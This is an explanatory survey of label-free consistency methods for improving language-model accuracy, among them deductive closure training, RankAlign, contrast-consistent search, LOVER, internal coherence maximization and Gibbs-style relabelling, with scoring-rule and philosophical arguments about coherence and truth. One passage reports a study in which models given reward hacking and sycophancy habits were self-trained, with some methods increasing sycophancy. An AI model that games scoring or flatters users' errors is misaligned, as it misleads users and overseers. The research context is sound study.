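On factual questions, consistency rose by 16.5 points, but the generator's accuracy rose by only 1.2, a smaller gain than from unfiltered training. The validator improved by 4.2 points. Accuracy was 10 points higher on the consistent examples than on the inconsistent ones, so agreement carried some information. But a validator that chooses correctly between two answers only 65% of the time is a weak filter. A model can check a sum by calculating it, but to check a fact such as Bruce Willis's first name, it mostly has to know the fact already.

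On the planning task, the validator was right 97% of the time, and one round of training with it raised the generator's accuracy by 19 points. This fits Pres and colleagues' argument that self-improvement in general depends on good answers being easier to recognise than to produce.

Two further rounds then removed most of this gain, even as consistency rose to 97%. If the generator's accuracy and this consistency rate were measured on the same problems, the validator must have approved a large share of the generator's wrong answers. The validator's 96% accuracy is evidence against this, but it may have been measured on different sums. Li and colleagues report average gains of 14% for the generator and 6.5% for the validator. The generator gained most on a test of which instructions to follow, where its score roughly doubled, so the averages are weak evidence about factual knowledge.

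### Closer agreement, worse answers

Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, repeated the comparison with a stricter measure. Across many candidate answers, including unlikely ones, they correlated how readily the model produces each answer with how readily it approves that answer. Their method trains the validator to rank the candidates in the same order as the generator. They also tested a version of Li and colleagues' consistency training. These results are for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. The generator's score is 100 if the right answer always ranks first and 50 if it always ranks second.

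| Training | Correlation | Generator score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 52.8 |
| Ordinary training on right answers | 18.4 | 59.3 |
| Consistency training | 20.1 | 59.3 |
| RankAlign | 56.8 | 9.6 |

In one extreme case, RankAlign nearly tripled the correlation but ruined the generator. With two Llama models, the generator's accuracy on TriviaQA hardly changed. The correlation rose by 32 points on average across all models and tasks. Consistency training improved the generator exactly as much as ordinary training on right answers did, but had almost no effect on the correlation. In this test the candidates came from the dataset, so even consistency training had access to right answers.

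Few studies compare consistency methods with plain self-training, but Africa and Mani (2026) did so in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They deliberately gave models bad habits, then trained them on their own outputs using several consistency methods. As a baseline, they trained some models on a single answer to each prompt, without comparing or selecting answers. Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, fell in 70% of baseline runs, about as often as with the consistency methods. As with DCT, much of the benefit came from self-labelling.

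Training on selected or revised answers increased sycophancy, which here meant agreeing with a user's wrong arithmetic. Sycophancy rose by 4.2 points when the model was trained on whichever of three answers it was most confident in, and by 7.8 points when it was trained on answers it had revised itself. The baseline barely changed it, lowering it by 0.7 points.

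## Can consistency pick out true answers without any labels?

Some methods rely on consistency more than Deductive Closure Training does. They search for the most consistent set of answers and treat it as true, without using labelled examples. This would be most useful for questions that people can't answer reliably.

### Looking for truth inside the model

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS examines a model's activations (the numbers the network computes internally as it reads a text) rather than its answers. A model that has learned to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, but its activations may still distinguish true statements from false ones.

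CCS turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both. The texts differ most obviously in their last word, which has nothing to do with truth. To remove this difference, CCS subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. A probe, a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations, then gives each text a probability of being true.

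Let p⁺ be the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text. The loss for one question is:

loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. A probe that gave 0.5 to everything would achieve that, so the second term also pushes the smaller probability towards 0. To answer the question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and says yes if the result is above 0.5. Here are some possible outputs for one question:

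| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | undecided |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | yes |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |

The last two rows have the same loss but opposite answers, so training sorts the questions into two groups without showing which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues measured accuracy with each group as "yes" and reported the higher result, but finding which is higher requires labels. They suggest that statements joined by "and" could identify the "yes" group without labels.

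Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after an adjustment that made the models choose each of the two options equally often, and a probe trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time. CCS was also less affected by misleading prompts. When Burns and colleagues put questions with wrong answers before each new question, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

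Most of the benefit seems to come from comparing a claim with its negation, and very little from the consistency loss, which requires their probabilities to sum to 1. Burns and colleagues also tried a method without this loss, based on principal component analysis (PCA), and it reached 70.1% accuracy. It takes the difference between the two activations in each pair, finds the direction in which these differences vary most, and splits the questions by their position along it.

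### Why other features pass the same test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the CCS loss cannot single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, a probe can output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 if the question has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two probabilities then sum to 1 and the smaller is 0, so the loss is zero, its lowest possible value.

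A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Start with any probe, and wherever its answer differs from the chosen property, replace both probabilities with 1 minus their value. The new probe follows the property and has the same loss, if the loss treats high and low probabilities symmetrically. (The original formula slightly favours low ones, which Farquhar and colleagues corrected.)

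These theorems show that such probes can exist, but not that training finds them. For example, a probe that computes a weighted sum of activations may be unable to count letters. Farquhar and colleagues therefore planted distracting features in real data and checked what the probes learned.

In the first experiment, Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, was given film reviews, and the probe was supposed to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. The PCA method and a clustering method also detected the random words.

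The second experiment used a more natural distractor. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion on whether the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the tone of the review. With an instruction-tuned model, the effect was similarly clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

In the third experiment, the task was to identify the topic of a text. The worked examples showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but the prompt did not state her opinion of the text to be classified. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer for companies while staying fairly accurate on other topics. The PCA and clustering methods mostly still classified companies correctly.

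Farquhar and colleagues expect that adding more constraints would exclude such features when they represent random words, but not when they represent people's beliefs. Suppose the activations include a record of the beliefs of someone who consistently mistakes sparrows for fish. A probe that reads this record would satisfy every constraint and still be wrong. Representing the beliefs of many different groups helps a model predict text from the internet, so its activations may contain many such records.

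The experiments don't establish that the probes found anyone's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe in the second experiment may only have detected whether the opinion and the proposed answer were the same word. Either way, it did not find the right answer. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the problem to the subtraction step, which removes the most prominent difference between the two texts. The next most prominent difference may or may not be truth.

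### Adding constraints between answers

CCS handles only questions with two possible answers. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs*, extended the idea to open questions with a method called LOVER. The model writes several solutions to each question, ten in their example, and LOVER groups them by final answer. It then adds "This is a true answer." or "This is a false answer." to each solution and trains a small network on the activations. The loss enforces three constraints:

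- **Negation:** as in CCS, the probabilities for the "true" and "false" versions of a solution should sum to 1, with one of them close to 0.
- **Within a group:** solutions with the same final answer should get the same probability.
- **Between groups:** exactly one final answer is right, so the probabilities of the different answers should sum to 1, with one answer taking nearly all of it.

The best version of LOVER adds up the probabilities in each group, which amounts to a weighted vote. Suppose six solutions end in 12 and get a probability of 0.3 each, while three end in 15 and get 0.8 each. The totals are 1.8 and 2.4, so LOVER picks 15 although 12 has more votes. Another version picks the answer of the single highest-scoring solution. These are the accuracies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

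| Model | Majority vote | LOVER, highest score | LOVER, weighted vote | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 43.8% | 50.4% | 53.1% | 61.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0% | 70.6% | 80.0% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.5% | 83.5% | 91.4% | 92.1% |

Across these models and four datasets, the weighted vote beat the majority vote by 3.3 points on average. Picking the highest-scoring solution did about 1 point worse than the majority vote, so the network's scores helped only when combined with voting.

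The logical constraints matter more here than in CCS. For Mistral on GSM8K, removing the negation constraint lowered the accuracy of the highest-score version from 50.4% to 34.8%, and removing the constraint between groups lowered it to 38.1%. Without the constraint between groups, the network tends to label every solution true. The weighted vote lost at most about 3 points, because it still depended on how many solutions gave each answer.

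The constraint between groups also helps determine which label means "true", a problem that CCS left open. If a question has three different answers, one must be true and two false, so swapping the labels would break the rule. But the argument of Farquhar and colleagues still applies, because a network that always marked the most common answer as true and the others as false would satisfy all three constraints perfectly, even when that answer was wrong.

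The constraint also assumes that one of the sampled answers is correct. Wang and colleagues checked this for a Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K and found a correct answer among ten samples for 91% of the questions. When all ten are wrong, the loss still trains the network to accept one of them.

### Labels that predict each other

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) relies less on logic and more on whether the labels form a recognisable pattern. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a list of unlabelled claims and a pretrained model, one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. ICM looks for labels that the model can predict from one another. It shows the model all the claims but one with their current labels, and reads off the probability of the remaining label. The score of a complete set of labels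 is:

score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of the labels) − (number of contradictions)

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of contradictory claims. The first pair is that lying is more harmless than honesty and that honesty is more harmless than lying. The second is that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. The table uses invented probabilities and α = 50, the value the researchers start with. Their formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

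| Labels | Probability of each label given the others | Sum of logs | Contradictory pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21 |
| true, false, true, false | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102 |
| false, true, true, false | 0.40 | −3.67 | 0 | −183 |
| true, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 | **−14** |

The first row has the correct labels and scores much higher than the second, which reverses them all. CCS could not distinguish such a pair, but ICM can because the model already associates honesty with harmlessness. The third row scores badly because its labels don't fit any single meaning of "harmless".

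The last row scores best, although it contains two contradictions. Labels that are all the same are very easy to predict, and with α = 50 the penalty for contradictions is too small to outweigh this. Wen and colleagues did find that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
2. It picks a claim, which may already have a label, and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the others.
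3. If two labels now contradict each other, it tries the consistent combinations for that pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
4. It accepts the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes accepts the change anyway, but less and less often as the search goes on.

Step 4 is simulated annealing, a standard technique that helps the search avoid getting stuck with a poor set of labels. The search can recover from a bad start because it can revisit earlier labels. Accuracy fell only moderately when all the initial labels were wrong.

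### How ICM compares with human labels

Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on the labels ICM had found. They compared these models with CCS probes, models trained on labels from GPT-4o, and models trained on labels from people or an answer key.

| Task | CCS | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels | Human labels or answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a GSM8K problem correct? | 67.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% (key) |
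| Is this answer to a TruthfulQA question true? | 63.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% (key) |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | – | 77.0% | 79.7% | 80.5% (key) |

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. ICM came within about 1 point of the answer key on the tasks that had one, and did better than human labels at judging replies. People were right about only 60% of the blog posts, so a model can sometimes learn more from its own labels than from human ones. Without examples, the Llama models scored between 48% and 60% on the first three tasks. They evidently had knowledge that direct questions did not bring out, much like GPT-3 in the maieutic prompting experiments.

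Wen and colleagues also used the method at a larger scale to train a reward model, which scores replies during reinforcement learning. They then used this reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. These scores came from another reward model and measure the quality of replies, so they provide little evidence about factual accuracy.

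ICM can find only distinctions that the model already makes. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the poem that mentioned the sun counted as the better one. The instructions asked only which poem was better. ICM was no more accurate than guessing, because the model doesn't use mentions of the sun to judge a poem's quality. The task was deliberately impossible, but the same limit should apply to facts. Making a model's labels predictable won't separate a true claim from a popular misconception if the model doesn't already distinguish them.

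### How much of ICM is logic?

Wen and colleagues attribute ICM's success mainly to mutual predictability. Removing the logical constraint made results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse. When judging replies, however, the search without the constraint almost always gave every example the same label. The constraint therefore served mainly to prevent this trivial solution, and very simple rules were enough to do so.

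For TruthfulQA, the rule may also have introduced labels by accident. Wen and colleagues describe the rule as "two different answers cannot both be true", but many TruthfulQA questions have several true answers. Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026), in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, found that the published code used the answer key to determine which answers were compatible.

One of their examples asks what it means for a nuclear reactor to go critical. Three of the four proposed answers are true, and the false one is that the reactor will explode. Four answers can be labeled true or false in 16 ways, but the code allowed only two of them, the correct labeling and the one with every label reversed. A model that correctly labeled the explosion answer false would therefore label the other three correctly too.

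This criticism weakens the claim that ICM matched the answer key without using it. Wen and colleagues had been suspicious of their own results, so they reran the method on a copy of the data without labels, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code. It is unclear how those checks handled the rule. The criticism does not seem to affect the comparisons of replies and blog posts, because the rule there, that A and B cannot each be better than the other, requires no answer key.

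### Resampling one label at a time

Choi and colleagues propose a simpler method, large language Gibbs, which uses no explicit logical constraints. It gives every claim an initial label, then revisits the claims one by one. For each claim, it shows the model the other claims and their current labels in shuffled order, then samples a new label from the model's probabilities. Unlike ICM, which searches for a single best set of labels, it keeps moving between plausible sets. After a warm-up period, it records 25 sets and takes a majority vote on each claim.

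The name comes from Gibbs sampling, a standard way to sample from a complicated probability distribution by updating one variable at a time. With exact probabilities, the process would sample from the model's joint distribution over all the labels. But a language model's probabilities depend on the order of the prompt and may not fit any single joint distribution, so the result is a compromise among those probabilities.

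Choi and colleagues compared the method with ICM, leaving out ICM's logical constraint because of the leak. They also tested a one-pass method in which the model labels the claims in random order, seeing its earlier labels as it goes, and 25 such passes vote on the result. These are the accuracies for two pretrained models:

| Method | Claims labelled together | TruthfulQA, Llama 8B | TruthfulQA, OLMo 32B | GSM8K, Llama 8B | GSM8K, OLMo 32B |
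|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1 | 58.8% | 61.0% | 53.3% | 60.4% |
| One pass, random order | 64 | 72.0% | 70.6% | 79.2% | 80.3% |
| ICM without logic | 64 | 70.1% | 70.9% | 69.9% | 78.7% |
| Large language Gibbs | 4 | 70.8% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 77.9% |
| Large language Gibbs | 64 | 74.4% | 77.6% | 88.8% | 86.9% |

Large language Gibbs beat ICM by 4 to 19 points when both labelled 64 claims together. Without its logical constraint, ICM also did worse than the one-pass method in three of the four tests. ICM may do better with a genuine constraint, since here it had no protection against giving every claim the same label.

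The last two rows help to separate logic from statistical fit. A group of four contains the proposed answers to one question, and these may contradict one another. A group of 64 adds the answers to 15 other questions chosen at random. Answers to different questions have no logical bearing on one another, but adding them raised Llama's accuracy on GSM8K from 71.0% to 88.8%. Most of that gain must therefore come from something other than removing contradictions. The labelled claims probably make the task clearer to the model, as worked examples in a prompt do.

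The advantage was smaller for models that had been further trained as assistants. On TruthfulQA, large language Gibbs scored 83.5% with the assistant version of OLMo, compared with 81.7% for ICM and 75.5% for direct answers. On GSM8K, it tied with the one-pass method at 92.2%. Choi and colleagues suggest that a model this strong has little to gain from making its answers agree.

### When the best fit is not the right answer

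Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that these methods can work without labels because pretraining supplies the missing supervision. A model trained on a large amount of mostly accurate text should assign a higher probability to a set of true answers than to a set of false ones. They define coherence as the log of the model's joint probability for all the answers. This joint probability is the probability of the first answer, times that of the second given the first, and so on.

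Choosing the most coherent combination of answers can differ from choosing the most probable answer to each question. In one example, people choose sauces for burgers and fries. Ketchup is the most popular choice for fries at 35%, compared with 30% for mayonnaise. But everyone who puts mayonnaise on fries also puts it on burgers, so mayonnaise on both is the most common combination, at 30%. No other combination exceeds 17.5%. The most coherent answer is therefore mayonnaise for both, although it is not the top choice for either food.

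Qiu and colleagues prove that a good pretrained model provides the best guarantee on worst-case accuracy among a family of related methods. The theorem assumes some labelled examples, and they caution that the method with the best guarantee may not perform best in practice. For methods that maximise coherence alone, they offer a conjecture and an informal argument.

One experiment supports the idea that true answers fit together better. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to difficult mathematics problems, as well as deliberately wrong but convincing ones. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it judged each solution separately. But the honest solutions to related problems made one another more predictable than the deceptive ones did. However, GPT-5 was told to make the errors convincing but wasn't told to make them consistent with each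 other. Consistent errors might have been harder to detect.

Another experiment suggests that pursuing coherence can lead a model to wrong answers. Qiu and colleagues used a method similar to large language Gibbs to have a one-billion-parameter Llama model answer 100 GSM8K problems and revise its answers over 40 rounds. In early trials, the process sometimes collapsed, and they suspect that it had settled on answers that fitted together well but were mostly wrong. To prevent this, they drew about half of the new answers from the original prompt, which did not include the model's revised answers.

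With this safeguard, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% in the best setting, averaged over 100 runs. On separate test questions, it rose from about 30% to 40%. But accuracy within a run peaked at 45.9% on average, about halfway through, and then fell. These figures overstate the fall, because the best round was picked in hindsight and some rounds score high by chance. Qiu and colleagues recommend stopping early, but without labels it is impossible to see when accuracy has peaked.

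## When must greater consistency bring greater accuracy?

Without labels, Qiu and colleagues could not tell when making their model more coherent had stopped helping. Moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones also requires no labels, but it always improves their total score, whichever statements turn out to be true. This guarantee applies only to the total score, and there is no similar guarantee for yes-or-no answers.

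### A gain that does not depend on the facts

The score here is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability assigned to a statement and the outcome, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and the score for several statements is the sum of their individual scores.

Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.5. The two should sum to 1 but sum to 1.2. The nearest pair that sums to 1 is 0.6 and 0.4.

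| The claim is | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 | 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 | 0.02 |
| false | 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 | 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 | 0.02 |

The gain is the same whether the claim is true or false, so we can be sure of the gain without knowing which. But the model's yes-or-no answer to the claim does not change, since 0.6 is still above one half.

The probabilities given to a claim and its negation can be plotted as a point in a square. The perfect forecast is the corner (1, 0) if the claim is true and (0, 1) if it is false, and the Brier score is the squared distance from the forecast to the correct corner. Coherent forecasts lie on the straight line between these two corners. The shortest path from (0.7, 0.5) to that line meets it at a right angle, so by Pythagoras' theorem, moving the forecast there lowers the Brier score by 0.1² + 0.1² =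 0.02 whether the claim is true or false.

The same argument works for any list of constraints. The coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of the permitted combinations of truth values, written as 0s and 1s. Moving to the nearest coherent forecast reduces the total squared error by at least the squared distance moved. For example, the rule that birds have feet requires "a sparrow has feet" to be at least as probable as "a sparrow is a bird". If a model gives these statements probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9, the nearest pair that satisfies the rule is 0.6 and 0.6.

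| Bird | Feet | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| false | true | 1.30 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| false | false | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

The statistician Bruno de Finetti discussed the result for the Brier score in 1974. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) extended it to every continuous "proper" scoring rule, meaning one that gives forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs. Someone who believes a claim with probability 0.6 expects a Brier score of 0.24 from announcing 0.6 and a worse score of 0.2425 from announcing 0.65. The absolute difference between probability and outcome is not proper, because the same person expects 0.48 from announcing 0.6 and a better score of 0.47 from exaggerating to 0.65. The first repair above also leaves the total of these differences unchanged, at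 0.8 if the claim is true and 1.2 if it is false.

Philosophers use these theorems to argue that degrees of belief should obey the probability axioms. An older argument is that someone with incoherent beliefs will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. For example, a person who pays 0.7 for a bet that returns 1 if a claim is true, and 0.5 for a bet that returns 1 if it is false, spends 1.2 and gets back 1. *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (Joyce, 1998) argues from accuracy instead of money. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) shows that the accuracy argument works under much weaker conditions than Predd and colleagues assumed.

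However, different error measures can need different repairs. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) proves similar guarantees for a family of these measures, but finds that a single repaired model can improve on all of them only under restrictive conditions.

### What the guarantee leaves out

When a model's answers are only slightly inconsistent, correcting them guarantees only a small gain in accuracy. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) cites an audit of Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities. Its probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should sum to 1, but the sum was off by 0.064 on average. Correcting a gap of that size guarantees an improvement of about 0.002 in the combined score of the two answers.

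Larger gaps appear when separate models or calls answer parts of one question. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example in which four specialist models each estimated the chance that one sector would produce the year's largest initial public offering by an American AI startup. The sectors covered every possibility, so the probabilities should have added up to 1, but none of the models knew about the others' questions, and the total was 2.5. Moving to the nearest coherent forecast guarantees a gain of about 0.56 in the total score.

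The guarantee also applies only to the total score, not to each answer. Kato describes a model that always gives a claim probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, but gives its negation 0.5 either way. When the claim is true, the repair changes 1 and 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.25. The total score improves from 0.25 to 0.125, but the answer to the claim, which was exactly right, is now off by 0.25. The repair spreads the error over both answers because the two probabilities give no basis for trusting one over the other.

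A better Brier score does not necessarily mean more right answers. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.55 to a true claim and 0.9 to its negation. If any probability above one half counts as a yes, the model has one answer right and one wrong. The nearest coherent pair is 0.325 and 0.675, which improves the total Brier score from 1.01 to 0.91 but makes both answers wrong. The score improves because the model is less confident in the negation, which it already had badly wrong.

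Once the probabilities are coherent, enforcing consistency cannot improve them further. Predd and colleagues also prove that no alternative to a coherent forecast is certain to do at least as well. Kato writes that an error in a coherent belief "leaves no trace" that a check without labels could find.

Models with more coherent forecasts tend to be more accurate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) found strong correlations between consistency and accuracy for some of its checks. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) compared 15 models on one-day forecasts about stocks, measuring incoherence by the profit that someone could lock in by betting against the forecasts. Ranking the models by this profit and by Brier score gave nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91. These correlations may arise simply because better models are both more coherent and more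 accurate. The profit differed by a factor of about 100 between the most and least coherent models, but the average Brier score ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. This small spread suggests that making the least coherent model coherent would not improve its accuracy much.

### When a constraint is false

The guarantee of greater accuracy covers every case that the constraints allow. If the constraints are wrong, the facts can fall outside those cases, and then the guarantee doesn't apply.

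Suppose a model gives each of two claims a probability of 0.8, and someone wrongly labels them mutually exclusive. The probabilities of mutually exclusive claims can sum to at most 1, so the repair lowers both to 0.5. If both claims are true, the total squared error rises from 0.08 to 0.50. This mistake is realistic because the rule that two different answers to a TruthfulQA question cannot both be true fails for many questions, such as the one about the nuclear reactor.

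A constraint with a few exceptions can still help on average. When exactly one of the two claims is true, the same repair improves the score from 0.68 to 0.50, a gain of 0.18, compared with a loss of 0.42 when both are true. Provided at least one claim is always true, the repair helps on average as long as both are true in fewer than 30% of cases. This limit is higher when the model is more confident. If it assigns each claim a probability of 0.95, the repair gains 0.405 when only one is true and loses 0.495 when both are, so the limit rises to 45%.

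Kotawala tested the repair on 1,876 groups of related forecasting questions with four language models. It clearly improved the Brier score for negations, for claims joined by "and", and for sets of outcomes of which exactly one must happen. For claims joined by "or", the gain was only 0.0027 and could have been chance. Kotawala attributes this to a small share of questions whose recorded outcomes broke the "or" rule.

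Leaving out a doubtful constraint is safer than including a false one. Fewer constraints allow more forecasts, so the repair changes the probabilities less and guarantees a smaller gain in accuracy, but the guarantee still holds.

### Yes-or-no answers

Suppose a model says yes to both a claim and its negation. Exactly one answer is right. Repairing the inconsistency means flipping one answer, which leaves either both right or both wrong. If a coin toss decided which to flip, the expected number of right answers would stay at one, so any expected gain has to come from information about which answer to keep.

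Other answers can provide that information. Take three equivalent questions, each of which the model answers correctly with probability 0.8, and let the majority settle all three. If the errors are independent, the majority is right when all three answers are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), which makes 89.6%. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Three equivalent questions | Right before | Right after the vote |
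|---|---|---|
| Each right with probability 0.8, independent errors | 80% | 89.6% |
| Each right with probability 0.8, errors always shared | 80% | 80% |
| Each right with probability 0.4, independent errors | 40% | 35.2% |

After the vote, the answers in every row are perfectly consistent. Copying the first answer to the other two questions would also make them consistent, but would leave accuracy at 80% in the first row. With five questions instead of three, accuracy after the vote rises to 94.2% in the first row and falls to 31.7% in the last.

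A model with an average accuracy of 80% does not necessarily belong in the first row. Suppose a model is always right on two thirds of the facts, but has only a 0.4 chance of being right on each question about the rest. Its average accuracy is still 80%, but the vote lowers it to 78.4%, because it can't improve answers that are already always right and it makes the others less accurate.

### When is a MaxSAT solution the most probable one?

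A weighted MaxSAT solver generalises this vote to answers with different confidences and to constraints other than equivalence. Its solution is the most probable set of truth values if three assumptions hold:

- Each answer is right with a known probability *p*, whether the statement is true or false.
- The errors are independent, given the facts.
- Before the model answers, every combination of truth values that the constraints allow is equally likely.

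The probability of a combination is then proportional to the product of *p* for each answer it keeps and 1 − *p* for each answer it overturns. Taking logarithms shows that the most probable combination is the one whose overturned answers have the smallest total weight, where an answer's weight is ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)).

These weights differ from raw confidences. Suppose one answer with *p* = 0.95 conflicts with two equivalent answers with *p* = 0.8 each. The pair has the higher total if we add the raw confidences, 1.6 to 0.95. But the correct weights are 2.94 for the single answer and 1.39 for each of the others, or 2.77 together, so the single answer is slightly more likely to be right, with a probability of 54%.

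Real systems can break all three assumptions. Macaw's "no" answers were nearly always right, but its "yes" answers were right only about half the time, so the same confidence could not imply the same accuracy for both. Most of the BeliefBank statements were false, so the permitted combinations were not equally likely. A solver treats related answers as independent when it counts fur and a tail as separate evidence that a rat is a cat.

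When the assumptions hold, the most probable combination of answers is the one most likely to be entirely correct, but it may not be the one with the most correct answers on average, as in the burgers and fries example.

### Does coherence make beliefs more likely to be true?

Philosophers have debated a broader version of this question. In a coherence theory of justification, a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs. To be coherent, the beliefs must support each other as well as be consistent. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, points out the obvious objection that a good novel can be very coherent without being true. The debate has therefore focused on whether more coherence makes truth more likely under favourable conditions.

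Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that making a set of beliefs more coherent often makes it less likely that all of them are true. In their example, a detective believes that a Mr. Dunnit committed a murder and that several witnesses saw him do it. But another credible witness saw him two hundred miles away. The detective then finds evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin. Adding the twin makes the detective's beliefs more coherent, but the new belief could be false, and adding a belief can never raise the probability that all the beliefs are true.

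Merricks (1995), in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, replied that this is the wrong probability to look at. The twin makes it more likely that Dunnit is guilty, and makes none of the detective's other beliefs less likely. People want true beliefs, and someone whose only aim was to have no false ones could believe almost nothing. (A model that answers "unknown" to everything follows the same strategy.)

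Olsson keeps the whole set in his reply but also takes into account that someone holds the beliefs or has reported them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* illustrates this with three sources, who respectively report that Tweety is a bird, cannot fly, and is a penguin. In a version with invented numbers, the probabilities before any reports are 1% that Tweety is a penguin, 1% that Tweety is another flightless bird, 49% that Tweety is a flying bird, and 49% that Tweety is a flightless animal other than a bird. The sources are independent, and each is ten times as likely to make its report if the report is true as if it is false.

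| | First two statements true | All three true |
|---|---|---|
| Before any reports | 2% | 1% |
| After the reports of those statements | 17% | 48% |

Although the larger set is less probable in the abstract, it is more probable given the reports, because the third report explains how the first two can both be true. Klein and Warfield's argument therefore doesn't show that more coherent reports are less likely to be true.

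When sources are independent, their agreement makes a claim more probable only if each source has some credibility on its own. Suppose a story has a probability of 10%, and each independent witness is three times as likely to tell it if it is true. One witness raises the probability to 25%, two raise it to 50% and three to 75%. If the witnesses are just as likely to tell the story when it is false, the probability stays at 10% however many of them agree. Michael Huemer and Olsson both proved versions of this result.

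### The impossibility results

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in 2003 that a more coherent set of statements is not always more likely to be true, other things being equal, even when the sources are credible and independent. They give a short version of the argument in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (2006). There they assume that all the sources are equally reliable, that coherence depends only on the probabilities of the statements, and that any two sets can be ranked by coherence.

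Let *aᵢ* be the probability, before any reports, that exactly *i* of the *n* statements are false. Let *x* be how likely a source is to report a false statement, relative to a true one. After the reports, the probability that all the statements are true is:

*a₀* ÷ (*a₀* + *a₁x* + *a₂x²* + … + *aₙxⁿ*)

Bovens and Hartmann compare two sets of three statements that are equally likely to be entirely true beforehand:

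| | None false | One false | Two false | Three false | All true after reports, *x* = 0.1 | All true after reports, *x* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 5% | 30% | 10% | 55% | 61% | **17%** |
| Set B | 5% | 20% | 70% | 5% | **65%** | 15% |

Set B is safer when the sources are reliable, because two false reports together are very unlikely and the main danger is a single false statement. With less reliable sources, two false reports become a serious possibility, so set A is safer. Whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, that set is less likely to be true at some level of reliability. Bovens and Hartmann think the weakest assumption is that any two sets can be ranked. For sets of only two statements, the problem disappears if the prior probability that both are true is also the same.

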